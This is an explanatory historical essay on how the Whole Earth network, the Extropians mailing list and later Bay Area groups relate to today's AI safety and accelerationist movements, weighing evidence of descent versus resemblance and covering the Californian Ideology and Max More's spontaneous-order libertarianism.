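# Countercultural and libertarian roots of the AI safety and accelerationist movements

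## The movements and the kinds of evidence about them

The AI safety movement holds that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, and that people must make it safe, slow it down or stop it. Accelerationists want to build it faster and with few rules. In the 1990s, some of the best-known people on both sides argued on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped technology would free them from ageing, scarcity and government.

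On 9 January 2026, four of the list's old regulars met online to debate the future of AI. *An extropian festival* (2026), a Mindplex review by a writer who places himself in the pro-AI camp, describes how far their views now differ. Max More, the philosopher who co-founded Extropianism, stressed the danger of not using AI, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI could help. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist, told the others, whom she had known for decades, "We're not aligned." The fourth participant was Anders Sandberg, who had gone on to become a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

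Yudkowsky's position has changed a lot since June 1999, when he ended a message to the list, *Re: Nextropians*, with a signature that included the lines "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity". Perry Metzger, the computer scientist who started the list in 1991, has changed his position much less. The undated staff page of the Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that opposes what it calls panic around AI, lists him as chairman. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the online movement called effective accelerationism, sits on the group's board.

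The list may have been only a place where people with these interests met, whatever they went on to believe, rather than the origin of both camps.

### The groups

The oldest group is the Whole Earth network, the people and publications around Stewart Brand in the San Francisco Bay Area. Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 as a guide to tools and books for people who wanted to educate themselves and shape their own surroundings. An online forum, the WELL, opened in 1985, and successor magazines ran until 2002. Fred Turner, the Stanford professor who wrote the standard history of the network, told NPR (2023) that the computer became a tool like those the *Catalog* offered.

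Three terms recur in the later history. Libertarians put individual liberty first and want a state that does little beyond protecting people, property and contracts. Anarcho-capitalists want no state and expect competing private firms to sell protection, courts and even law. Transhumanists think people should use technology to go beyond human limits of lifespan, intelligence and body. Transhumanists need not be libertarians. The World Transhumanist Association, for example, presented itself as the moderate, "liberal democratic" wing, according to a critic's directory, *CGS Advocates for transhuman*.

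The Extropians combined all three. More grew up in Bristol and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate. In 1988 he founded the movement with Tom W. Bell, a fellow libertarian who wrote as T. O. Morrow. Their magazine was called *Extropy*, their word for the opposite of entropy. The circle grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, and according to *The Subculture*, they set up the Extropy Institute in 1990. Its board closed it in 2006, declaring the mission "essentially completed".

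The Bay Area rationalists formed around Yudkowsky's writing in the 2000s and the forum LessWrong, which opened in 2009. They aim to reason better, and many fear AI. Yudkowsky left school after the eighth grade and came to the Bay Area in the early 2000s. The New Yorker counts among his best-known works "The Sequences", a vast series of essays on how to think, and a Harry Potter fan fiction of more than 600,000 words.

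Philosophers and students around William MacAskill and Toby Ord named effective altruism in Oxford in 2011. Its members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many began with global poverty, but some came to think that preventing human extinction would do more good, which made the movement one of the main funders of AI safety work.

The AI safety movement overlaps with both. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces its outlook to Yudkowsky and to Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who also took part in the Extropians list, and finds that effective altruism heavily influenced it. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), some people use the term for preventing any harm from AI and others mainly for preventing catastrophe. The movement discussed here is concerned with catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose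 company Mechanize has been attacked by members of the movement, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that it has no single unifying text, only a central figure in Yudkowsky. By 2026, some people well inside the AI industry shared the movement's worries. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

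In this report, accelerationism means the pro-AI Silicon Valley view unless otherwise noted. An older philosophical accelerationism goes back to the British writer Nick Land. The most visible form of the Silicon Valley version is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began online in 2022. Verdon, a physicist by training, promoted it under the name Beff Jezos. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, urges readers to let the free market find uses for new technology and warns against over-regulation. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* attributes e/acc's sudden popularity to a feeling among many technologists who do not work on AI that public worry about their industry had gone too far.

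| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1968 | Brand publishes the first *Whole Earth Catalog* |
| 1985 | The WELL opens |
| 1988 | More and Bell launch *Extropy* |
| 1991 | Metzger starts the Extropians list |
| March 1993 | Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, presents his paper on the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky co-founds the institute that later becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley |
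| 2002 | The last Whole Earth magazine appears |
| 2006 | The Extropy Institute closes |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2011 | Effective altruism takes its name |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2022 | Effective accelerationism begins |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4 |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
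| January 2026 | More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debate AI |
| September 2026 | Extinction warnings by staff of AI companies draw wide attention |
| December 2026 | The two camps remain opposed over whether to slow AI |

### What would show descent

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether one group descends from another: people who belonged to both, texts that passed between them, money, and the members' own testimony.

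Wei Dai, who proposed a forerunner of Bitcoin, is a clear example of someone who took part in several of these groups in succession. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* places him on the Cypherpunks list, a forum for cryptography and privacy, from 1994 to 1996, on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4, a list about the Singularity, from 2002 to 2008, and on LessWrong from 2009. Extropian arguments could therefore have reached the rationalists through him, but his presence in these groups doesn't show which ones did, since people change their minds between one group and the next. Yudkowsky, for example, kept his interest in superintelligence but lost his enthusiasm for building it.

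Membership can also be very thin evidence. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (1994), forwarded by James Wilson, counts the list's traffic for late May and early June of that year. One of the three most frequent posters wrote from an address at the WELL. That poster sent only two messages in the period and may have used the WELL just for email, so the address is weak evidence of a link between Brand's circle and More's.

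Texts are better evidence of what people could have read. The summer issue of Whole Earth Review (1993) carried an article on cypherpunks and electronic money by Kevin Kelly, a long-standing Whole Earth editor, and notices of two books on nanotechnology, *Nanosystems* and *Unbounding the Future*. Eric Drexler, who wrote the first and co-wrote the second, appears on the usual lists of notable Extropians. The contents page shows that the Whole Earth and Extropian circles had some reading in common, but showing influence would take a quotation, a reply or a borrowed argument. Texts can also be evidence against an expected influence. The founding text of e/acc expressly contrasts e/acc with transhumanism, on the ground that e/acc has no special loyalty to biological life, and the text's original version had a note directing readers to Land.

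Grant records can show who kept an institution alive and when, including dates and sums that people often forget. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper hostile to the AI safety movement, describes a community with shared methods and "overlapping funding networks". But funding is poor evidence of where a belief came from, because a donor may support people who already agree with him, or support them for another reason entirely. Verdon's hardware company, Extropic, raised $14.1 million to build a new kind of computer for AI. Its name suggests a link to Max More's extropianism, but the investment doesn't show whether the investors had ever heard of More.

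Witnesses are most reliable on plain facts they were in a position to know. When a member reported in 2001 that he had found evidence in the archive that Metzger founded the list, More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, confirmed it and gave the year as 1991. Witnesses are much less reliable about influence, and some have a stake in it. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) summarises an essay by a former administrator of the list, who traces Bitcoin, rationalism and the study of existential risk to the Extropians and presents his own philosophy as a continuation of theirs. He may well be right about some of it. Jon Evans, a later chronicler, gives an even tidier account in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (2022), in which a teenage genius joins a mailing list and effective altruism, AI risk, cults and Bitcoin follow.

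Testimony may also describe only a resemblance between movements. Giulio Prisco, an Extropian since the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". His remark is decent evidence that e/acc feels like Extropianism to someone who knew the older movement well, but it is no evidence that Verdon learned anything from that movement.

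### Descent, resemblance and common causes

Descent means that a later group took an idea from an earlier one, directly or indirectly, whereas groups can resemble each other without any such link. Brand wrote that "we are as gods and might as well get good at it", and More declared "no limits unquestionable" in a profile in the Ottawa Citizen (1995). Both men flatter human power here, and a writer looking for a lineage could pair the two lines. But in the same profile the Extropians dismiss "eco-panic" and limits to growth, while Brand's magazines gave ecology a great deal of room. The Observer (1995) printed many of the same sentences as the profile, so the two newspapers count as one source.

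A common cause is harder to rule out. Two groups may share an idea because both took it from a third source, most obviously science fiction. The 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review* that covered the cypherpunks also reviewed the novel *Snow Crash* and printed a piece by the novelist Bruce Sterling. On the Extropian side, Fehlinger (2001), in *Diminishing degrees of separation*, describes introducing a friend who already read Sterling to the novels of Greg Egan, which "naturally" led Fehlinger to mention the list. Fear of thinking machines is also older than any of these groups, so someone alarmed by AI in 2026 need not have got the idea from the Extropians. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might displace people as the dominant beings on Earth, and robots wiped out humanity in a Karel Čapek play staged in Prague in 1921.

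Shared commercial interests can also explain what the movements have in common. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin philosophical cover for the industry's "same old impulses". If that is right, the movements' commercial setting explains more than their intellectual ancestry does. The charge fits a start-up founder who opposes regulation better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants the industry's main product banned.

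A peculiar detail that two groups would be unlikely to think of separately can help distinguish descent from the alternatives. One example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything, including people, to do so. Bostrom made it famous, but at the January 2026 debate both Sandberg and Yudkowsky said they might have thought of it first. It therefore seems very likely that the idea passed from the Extropians' circle into the literature on AI risk, though even the people who were present cannot settle who invented it.

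### The archives and their gaps

The Whole Earth network's printed record is well preserved. Gray Area, a San Francisco arts organisation, opened the *Whole Earth Index* with the Internet Archive in October 2023. The index offers what it calls a "nearly-complete" run from 1968 to 2002. Long Now's *The Lasting Whole Earth Catalog* (2023) gives the size of the collection as more than 130 publications and about 20,000 pages. The collection covers only printed works, so it leaves out the conversations on the WELL. The magazines also neglected some subjects, and Turner and other scholars have criticised the Catalog for being slow to take up feminism. The magazines printed long quarrels, including attacks on Brand's own positions, so a sentence quoted from them may contradict his views.

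The Extropians left a less complete record. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduced a searchable copy of about 130,000 messages, written by some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. Its maker then added the successor list, which brought the total to about 256,000 messages over 20 years. Nearly everything from the years before 1996, when the community formed, is missing, though private copies may still exist. In the early days members paid to belong and had to promise not to copy messages to outsiders. In a remark quoted in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Hal Finney, a cryptographer and early Bitcoin user, called this a policy of "quasi-secrecy". He thought much of the list's best discussion was permanently lost. When Yudkowsky learned in 1999 that nobody had archived the early years, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library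 of Alexandria.

Metzger, who founded the list, had only just rejoined it when he wrote *Is "Extropian Greed" an oxymoron?* in March 1997, having left "many years ago", so his most active period falls in the gap in the archive. The 17 issues of *Extropy* partly make up for this. Scans of all of them are online, but some have no searchable text, so a keyword search will miss them. The archives have a smaller gap in 2003. Dai (2003), in *Re: Parallel Universes*, was still replying to Yudkowsky on the old list on 11 February, and the official archive of the new list starts in October. Dates also need checking, because one index gives the last message in its folder as February 2036.

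The surviving evidence is easy to misuse. The standard roster of the mailing list's notable members has eleven names, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Finney and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. That is about half a percent of the authors in the older archive, and some of the eleven hardly wrote. Prisco recalls that Assange mostly "lurked". They became famous later and for various reasons, so a history based on them will read whatever made them famous back into the 1990s. It will also make the mailing list look more united than it was. In July 1997, in *AMG, statism, fuzzy thinking, etc*, Metzger grumbled that he would prefer a certain "statist" not to hang around, so at least one person whom he did not count as a libertarian was posting there.

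Quoting a message without its thread is similarly misleading. In March 1997 Metzger complained that Extropians talked about getting rich and living forever but did little about either. He was backing an anonymous essay that many members had already denounced, and he conceded in a follow-up that the charge did not fit all of them. The economist Robin Hanson quoted that follow-up on 2 April in *disappointing responses* (1997). A hostile history could easily quote the complaint without this context.

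## Autonomy as self-reliance with tools: the Whole Earth network

To readers of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, autonomy meant self-reliance. Someone with good tools and information could learn, build and make a living without depending on a corporation, a university or a government office. Brand's line about being "as gods" comes from the *Catalog*'s 1968 opening statement, where he also announced a new realm of personal power.

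In the 2025 interview *from counterculture to cyberculture*, Fred Turner told the writer Jasmine Sun that the line reflected its time. Only 23 years after the Second World War, people knew that nuclear weapons could destroy the Earth, a frightening, godlike power. Cheap flights, cars and record players had also given ordinary Americans abilities that their grandparents never had. In Turner's reading, Brand invited his readers to use these more pleasant powers to become the people they wanted to be.

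The ideal of self-reliance with tools is compatible with different views about how much a government should tax or regulate. A reader of the Whole Earth Catalog could buy tools and still vote for a bigger welfare state. But the ideal makes government seem less important, which later made it easy to combine with techno-libertarianism, the view that digital technology and markets should develop with as little state interference as possible.

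### Two countercultures

*From counterculture to cyberculture* (Turner, 2006) divides the 1960s counterculture into two movements, though it is usually described as one, whose members marched against the Vietnam War by day and took LSD at night. The New Left, strongest in Berkeley, organised and marched to change politics. The group Turner calls the New Communalists, based in San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district, thought politics had failed and looked to technology and changed consciousness instead. Many of them left the city to found communes. When Turner told Todd Gitlin, a leader of the New Left, that he was writing about Brand, Gitlin said "Ugh, that guy", and Brand said the same about Gitlin.

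It is uncertain how many people moved to communes, and Turner gives only rough figures. In the book he writes that tens of thousands of young people set out to establish communes between 1967 and 1970. He told Sun that between 750,000 and a million Americans entered communal living between 1966 and 1973. The two figures could both be right, because the second covers more years and includes people who joined communes that others had founded.

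Turner uses cybernetics to explain why people who hated the military would want the products of military research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had worked on military projects during World War II, described cybernetics as the science of control through communication. He came to see machines, living things and societies as systems that steer themselves by sending signals and responding to what comes back. Many hippies read Wiener, and Turner thinks they found him comforting. If the whole world was one pattern of information, harmony might be possible without armies or political parties, and small devices that changed what people saw and heard could change society.

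As early as 1941, the architect Buckminster Fuller had written about a "comprehensive designer" who would take the products of heavy industry and "valve" them down into individual lives. This idea gave the New Communalists a way to keep consumer goods such as stereos while rejecting the Pentagon.

The *Catalog* put Fuller's advice into practice. Brand and his wife Lois drove a truck from commune to commune to find out what people needed. They then published the *Catalog* twice a year for four years and sold more than a million copies. Readers used it to find out where to get things, most of which they could not order from the *Catalog* directly. Other readers sent in many of the recommendations, which included an address, so a hippie in one valley could discover a commune in the next. Turner therefore treats the *Catalog* as an information system as well as a shopping guide.

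Turner's best evidence is that about 80 percent of the items in the *Catalog* were books. Wiener's *Cybernetics* also appeared near an early Hewlett-Packard desktop calculator, which had little obvious use on a farm. Turner concludes that the shift from physical tools to information had already happened by the late 1960s, long before these readers had computers. The count is easy to check now that the *Catalog* is online, but it is less conclusive than he suggests, because a beginner might well learn farming from a book.

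This kind of self-reliance depended heavily on other people's work. Factories made the tools, and the geodesic dome, the communes' favourite building, had earlier housed military radar. In 1969 the *Catalog* carried a notice on how to get used army gear, which pained Turner, who had spent years interviewing combat veterans. Anna McCarthy's 2008 review, *Fred Turner*, quotes his finding that the *Catalog* "almost completely ignored" the war, and his description of the new elite that gathered around the *Catalog* as masculine, entrepreneurial, well-educated and white.

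The communes tested whether people with the right tools and outlook could do without formal government, and most did badly. In Reimagining the Internet's *The Real Silicon Valley, with Fred Turner*, a podcast recorded in 2021, Turner says he had expected free love and relaxation. With few exceptions, the former members he interviewed described white, conventional households in which charismatic men took charge. He thinks this tends to happen when a group tries to rule itself by shared consciousness, because it has no agreed procedure for restraining a forceful person. His interviews can't show how common the problem was across all communes, but they are a serious objection to the idea that tools and good intentions can replace institutions.

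### From the *Catalog* to *Wired*

By the early 1980s the communes had mostly collapsed, and many of Brand's friends needed work. They lived in northern California, where the computer industry was growing quickly. Its engineers had money and prospects but thought of themselves as nerds, whereas Brand had been a celebrity. The two groups met most famously at the Hackers Conference of 1984. According to Turner, programmers there decided they were hippies too, and hippies began to see themselves as hackers.

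The WELL followed in 1985. Larry Brilliant, who owned a conferencing system, suggested putting the *Catalog* on it, but Brand preferred to use it for conversation. He kept the price low and invited Bay Area computer people and Grateful Dead fans. He also gave free accounts to journalists, including John Markoff of the New York Times, who then wrote about the WELL. Their coverage is a large part of why a small forum became the standard example of an online community. Anyone could join in principle, but newcomers complained that members spoke "Bay Arean", and much of the social life took place at parties in the office.

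Brand and several associates also set up the Global Business Network, a consultancy whose clients included Royal Dutch Shell. In 1993 members of the same circle helped to create *Wired*, the magazine that did the most to present the internet as a revolution. *All power to the robots* (Durham, 1995) follows Kevin Kelly, *Wired*'s executive editor, from *Whole Earth Review* through the Hackers Conference and the WELL to *Wired*. Kelly's career is the clearest evidence that *Wired* descended from the Whole Earth network, because he had also edited *Whole Earth Review*. That magazine had published Vernor Vinge's essay on the Singularity, so its readers met some of the ideas that later preoccupied people who worried about AI.

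Turner argues that the New Communalists always had a good deal in common with the free-market right. He disagrees with the many people who take *Wired*'s cover of Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, as proof that business and the right had captured the counterculture. When Brand wanted to change society in 1968, he chose to make a mail-order catalogue, with the outdoor retailer L.L. Bean in mind. He and his friend Paul Hawken, who founded a garden-tool company, thought business was by far the best way to make social change. Gingrich rejected the drugs and free love of the 1960s but readily accepted the individual entrepreneur.

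Turner reached these conclusions by working backwards. He moved to California in 1996, saw old hippies celebrating computers in *Wired*, and traced them through earlier magazines to the *Catalog*. This method suits the question of how *Wired* came about. It works less well for describing the New Communalists as a whole, because someone who read the *Catalog* but never took up computing was unlikely to appear in his account. It also can't show whether personal computing would have developed differently without Brand's involvement.

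Turner told Reimagining the Internet that the technical world of the 1940s "brought us hippies", who then made an existing move towards computing respectable. He said people had widely misread his book as claiming that the counterculture created the internet. In the laboratories of the Second World War, scientists, soldiers and administrators had worked together with little regard for rank or field. They became used to talking about systems and information, and they were quite entrepreneurial. The New Communalists adopted much of this style but rejected the weapons.

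Sun reports that people who expect human-level AI often ask her whether the body isn't just a system of information. Turner recognises the idea as Wiener's. An AI researcher could have picked it up from the *Catalog* and its successors, but could more easily have learned it from computer science, which grew out of the same wartime research. In that case the hippies and the researcher got the idea from the same source, not from each other.

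### The Californian Ideology

In 1995 two lecturers at the University of Westminster in London gave the outlook of *Wired* a hostile name. Barbrook and Cameron (1995), in *The Californian Ideology*, called it a mix of cybernetics, free-market economics and "counter-culture libertarianism". The view they attacked can be set out as five premises:

1. New communications technology determines how society develops, whatever people vote for.
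2. This technology moves power from large organisations to individuals.
3. Individuals use that power best by trading and starting companies.
4. A government that interferes with technology or markets does damage, and in the end it will lose its power anyway.
5. Political argument about the future is therefore a waste of time.

Barbrook and Cameron trace the first two premises to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who predicted in the 1960s that electronic media would overthrow big business and big government. They attribute the third to the New Right, and argue that it appealed to the "virtual class" because of how its members worked. These were the engineers, programmers and designers whom companies couldn't put on an assembly line. They earned good money and controlled their own pace of work, so the market felt to them like hippie freedom. But they worked on fixed-term contracts and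 could easily end up without a job.

The Californians disagreed about the third premise. Howard Rheingold, who wrote about the WELL, expected online communities to replace corporations and big government with a gift economy in which people shared information freely. Gingrich and his advisers Alvin and Heidi Toffler expected a vast electronic marketplace. Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology survived because its followers could believe in both futures at once.

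Their main objection is that the industry depended on state money. IBM built an early programmable computer because the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Public money paid for California's irrigation, highways and universities, and military orders supported its electronics companies for decades. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, American manufacturers who advocated free enterprise joined a government-sponsored cartel.

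This is strong evidence against the view that heroic entrepreneurs built the internet by themselves. It also counts against the *Catalog*'s version of autonomy, since the calculator, the dome and cybernetics all owed something to the military. But it doesn't refute the fourth premise, because a libertarian could accept these facts and reply that the state should leave now that the expensive early research is done. Barbrook and Cameron answered that argument by pointing to Minitel, the network that France's nationalised telephone company built up by giving away terminals. Barbrook was later more cautious about this example, telling Schneider in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023) that extending Minitel across Europe would have been really difficult because the national telephone monopolies would have had to cooperate.

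The essay also rests on less research than its fame suggests. Barbrook admitted to Schneider that he and Cameron did no research in the Bay Area because they were too busy setting up a master's degree. They relied on books, magazines and the internet. Barbrook says it also helped that he had grown up around American politics, which his father taught at Kent University in England. In his introduction to Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015), he recalls that they wrote the essay over a few weeks with "plenty of beer and weed". The essay is best read as a clever attack on the contents of one magazine, and it provides little reliable evidence of what programmers in general believed.

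According to Barbrook, Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, had to defend the magazine. Kelly, however, writes in a later blog post, *The California Ideology*, that he at first thought the ideology was "imaginary" but came to believe it exists. He describes a mixture of venture capital, start-up fever, open-source faith and new-age bodywork that he believes is centred in California. He doesn't answer the point about state money.

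Kelly's change of mind may not be independent evidence, because he recommends Turner's book in the same post and may have taken part of his account of his own past from it. His memory of the episode also seems inexact, since he remembers hearing the term in the 1980s, years before Barbrook and Cameron published their essay.

The two best-known accounts of this history disagree about the counterculture's link to Silicon Valley's politics. Barbrook and Cameron argue that commerce took over the work of radicals who had built community radio stations and home-made computer clubs. Twenty years later, Barbrook still said *Wired* was wrong to identify Silicon Valley's free-market politics with the San Francisco counterculture. Turner thinks the identification is largely correct for the New Communalists. He has the better evidence about Brand, whose commercial methods are documented in print from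 1968. Barbrook and Cameron may still be right about the activists they had in mind, many of whom belonged to the New Left and would have objected to being compared to L.L. Bean.

Computer scientists had a similar quarrel in 2018, when Moshe Vardi published a column called "How the Hippies Destroyed the Internet". A reader replied in Communications of the ACM that Vardi was really complaining about capitalism. If Turner is right about Brand, the blame is hard to divide between the counterculture and capitalism, because Brand and his friends were enthusiastic about both.

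Barbrook and Cameron also mention the "West Coast's Extropian cult", whose "post-human" philosophy had found admirers among European artists and academics. So at least two observers were already grouping the Whole Earth circle with the Extropians in 1995, though they were hostile critics writing from far away, and they offer no evidence that the two circles had influenced each other. They also thought rich Californians wanted AI to provide servants who would never rebel, and they compared it to the golem, the obedient clay figure of Jewish legend.

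### The Texan Ideology

Thirty years after Barbrook and Cameron's essay, Turner wrote a successor, "The Texan Ideology". It appeared in the American magazine The Baffler some time after an April 2025 interview with him, according to New Books Network's *Fred Turner on Countercultures, Cybercultures, and Californian and Texan Ideologies*. (Roughly) Daily's *I have said that Texas is a state of mind* reprints long passages from it.

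Turner argues that both the business and the religion of the technology industry have changed. In the 1990s companies were building a global network, and the hippie search for shared consciousness suited people whose job was to connect everyone. Now that the network exists, companies profit by collecting the data people produce on it and selling the patterns. Turner compares this with drilling for oil. Texas has a long history of extracting wealth from land and labour, and a conservative Christianity that honours the men who do it. His examples include Elon Musk, who now calls himself a "cultural Christian", and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, who took his free-market think tank with him when he moved to Texas.

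The idea of autonomy has also changed. Brand's reader took a few industrial products home and used them to live differently, whereas the hero of the Texan story owns the industry. Turner's opening example is Tesla's factory near Austin, which has twenty thousand employees. Hardly any of them can be self-reliant in the *Catalog*'s sense while at work.

Dislike of regulation has persisted since the move. Turner quotes a February 2025 article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, that called for sweeping deregulation and praised the loose rules of the Texas oil boom. He thinks several generations of technology entrepreneurs have wanted the state to prepare the ground for exploration and then get out of the way. The historian Quinn Slobodian sees a larger break. In *How 'Muskism' Is Changing American Capitalism*, from Capitalisn't, he argues that men like Musk want to make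 the government a dependent client of their companies, which would be far from both the commune and the free market.

Turner's case rests heavily on a few very rich men, and it is too early to say whether others will follow them. New Books Network describes the move to Texas as "perhaps only brief", and Turner allows that expensive housing and bad schools might eventually turn Texans against the newcomers. The older label, the "Californian Ideology", is also still in use. In the 2025 anniversary post *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, Schneider writes that the critique has become a "badge of honor" for the new right in technology. Barbrook told Schneider in 2023 that the Californian mixture of hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs was forming again around cryptocurrency and AI.

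### "Machines of Loving Grace"

The most visible link between the 1960s counterculture and a present-day AI company is the title of an essay that Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei published in October 2024. "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about the good that powerful AI could do, takes its title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan (Daily Maverick, 2024).

Brautigan wrote the poem in January of that year, when he was poet-in-residence at the California Institute of Technology. That April the Communication Company in San Francisco printed the collection named after it. There were 1,500 copies, all free, according to Brautigan Archives' *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*. In *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, Brautigan pictures a "cybernetic meadow" where animals and computers live in harmony. Deer stroll past the computers, and people have returned to nature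 because they no longer have to work.

The poem fits Turner's history well. Brautigan uses the word "cybernetic" three times in a short poem, a year before Brand published the first *Catalog*, so Wiener's vocabulary had reached literary San Francisco by then. The poem is good evidence about the culture of 1967, but much weaker evidence about Amodei.

Amodei certainly took the phrase "machines of loving grace" from Brautigan's poem, since it is too distinctive to be a coincidence. But the poem is Brautigan's most frequently reprinted, so Amodei could have found it without ever reading the *Whole Earth Catalog*. His attitude to it is also unclear. In *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, North (2025) wonders whether the title is lightly ironic or betrays a "deep dreaminess". Critics likewise disagree about whether the poem is a sincere utopia or a satire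 of one.

Amodei could have borrowed his title sincerely without adopting the *Catalog*'s idea of autonomy. Brand wanted people to get good at using powerful tools. The people in Brautigan's meadow don't need to be good at anything, because the machines look after them, and Brautigan doesn't say what would happen if they wanted the machines to stop. The title is therefore best treated as an allusion. Showing descent would take more evidence, such as Amodei's own account of where he found the poem, or an argument in his essay that he could only have got from Brand's circle.

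## Autonomy as freedom from the state: the Extropians

To the Extropians, autonomy meant that nobody else, least of all a government, should decide how a person lives. Readers of the *Whole Earth Catalog* wanted to find good tools, while the Extropians worried more that someone would forbid them to use the tools. Their usual example was medicine: an American who wanted to try a new drug against ageing had to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to allow companies to sell it.

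*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), a version of the movement's creed that More posted to the list, said that Extropians wished to judge the risks of experimenting on themselves and would take responsibility for the results. It rejected coercion even when the purpose was to protect the person being coerced. More and Bell had expressed this more forcefully around 1989 in an "Extropian Declaration", which denied all limits on their wills and named those limits as "Ignorance, State, Religion and Death". When More reposted the declaration in 1999, he reminded readers that he and Bell had written it in fun.

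Some members came to these views through experience. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical essay by an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, describes Sasha Chislenko, a programmer who had left the Soviet Union illegally. Chislenko took "smart drugs" to think more clearly and was outraged that any government claimed a right to regulate them. Yudkowsky traced his libertarianism partly to his parents, who had lovingly tried to cure his lack of energy. He recovered only when they let him run his own life, and he thought governments failed their citizens in the same way. These experiences explain why the two men disliked being managed, but a society with little or no government might still work badly, and Max More tried to show that it would work well.

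### "Order Without Orderers"

Spontaneous order is Friedrich Hayek's term for order that arises from many people's actions without anyone designing it. The idea is much older than the Extropians. According to Barry's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, social scientists neglected it for much of the twentieth century, partly because they admired the control and exact prediction that physicists had achieved. In *Order Without Orderers* (1991), More cited both Hayek and Barry and applied the idea to transhumanism.

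Max More contrasts spontaneous orders with constructed ones, such as cars, paintings and computer programs, which somebody plans. Nobody planned the English language. Its speakers die and others replace them, yet it remains the same language because people go on using words in related ways. He thinks people overlook spontaneous orders for three reasons. The orders can be too complex for one mind to grasp, they consist of relations that nobody can see without a theory, and they have no purpose of their own. A market, for example, has no goal, although millions of people pursue their own goals in it.

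The order comes from rules. In the Game of Life, a computer grid invented by the mathematician John Conway, each cell turns on or off according to the state of its neighbours. A few such rules produce moving patterns that no programmer specified. In a market the rules are property rights, which More bases on each person's ownership of themselves.

His argument against central planning is that planners can't get the knowledge they need. A good shopkeeper knows things about her customers that she can't put into words, so she couldn't report them to a planner. The planner's statistics are also out of date by the time they arrive. Prices avoid the problem, because when the shopkeeper finds a better way to work, she can charge less, and her customers respond without needing to know why. In More's view, no amount of computing power would let a planner do as well.

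H. G. Wells had imagined scientific experts running the world for everyone's benefit. Max More rejected this kind of planning for transhumanists, even though their aim of changing human nature might seem to require it more than any other. He argued that a government unable to plan an industry would be no better at planning the evolution of humanity. If people changed themselves in different ways, they would discover things a single plan would miss, and others could copy what worked. Spontaneous order therefore limits the means transhumanists may use, since they can become whatever they like only if they don't interfere with anyone else's development.

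More concluded that the government should abolish the FDA and the laws restricting genetic self-modification and mind-enhancing drugs, and he hoped for a constitutional right to modify oneself. He wanted parents to choose their children's genes without government control, but also to bear the social costs of having children. He blamed the FDA for many thousands of early deaths a year, an argument about the harm caution can do that he later built into his proactionary principle. But he explicitly declined to say whether a market needs a state to enforce property rights. In a footnote, he directed readers to Bell and to the economist David Friedman, who thought it did not.

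The argument is much stronger against a planned economy than against the FDA. Planners would need to know what everyone wants, but a drug regulator only needs to know whether a given drug does more harm than good, and it may well know more about that than a patient does. Max More counted the deaths caused by delay but gave no figure for the deaths that testing prevents.

Pollution is also a difficulty for More's position, because polluters harm other people. He proposed extending property rights, and in 1995 he told the Ottawa Citizen that privatising the air would help. Chislenko once told Goertzel, half joking, that people who couldn't pay for air should suffocate. A more practical objection is that smoke from one factory may reach a million people, each of whom would have to trace the harm and make a claim.

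In a later exchange on the list, More conceded that free markets may not produce the best result, but he still thought they did better than any other known system. He added that he knew no way to identify a good result except through the free choices of people making contracts. By that standard, his claim that markets give better results is nearly true by definition, and someone who judges results by health or equality has no reason to accept it.

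### Computing as a market

More found an example of spontaneous order in computing. In 1988 Eric Drexler and Mark Miller, a software designer, published papers on agoric systems, which they named after the Greek word for a marketplace. Normally a central program divides a computer's memory and processor time among the other programs, but Miller and Drexler proposed that the programs should buy these resources instead.

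Suppose a computer sells its processor time one second at a time. A payroll program that must finish by five o'clock bids 8 credits for the next second. A search program with a user waiting bids 5, and a backup program that can run at any time bids 1. The payroll program wins and pays. Once it finishes, the search program can run, and the backup program buys cheap time at night. The bids show how urgent each job is, so no central scheduler has to determine it.

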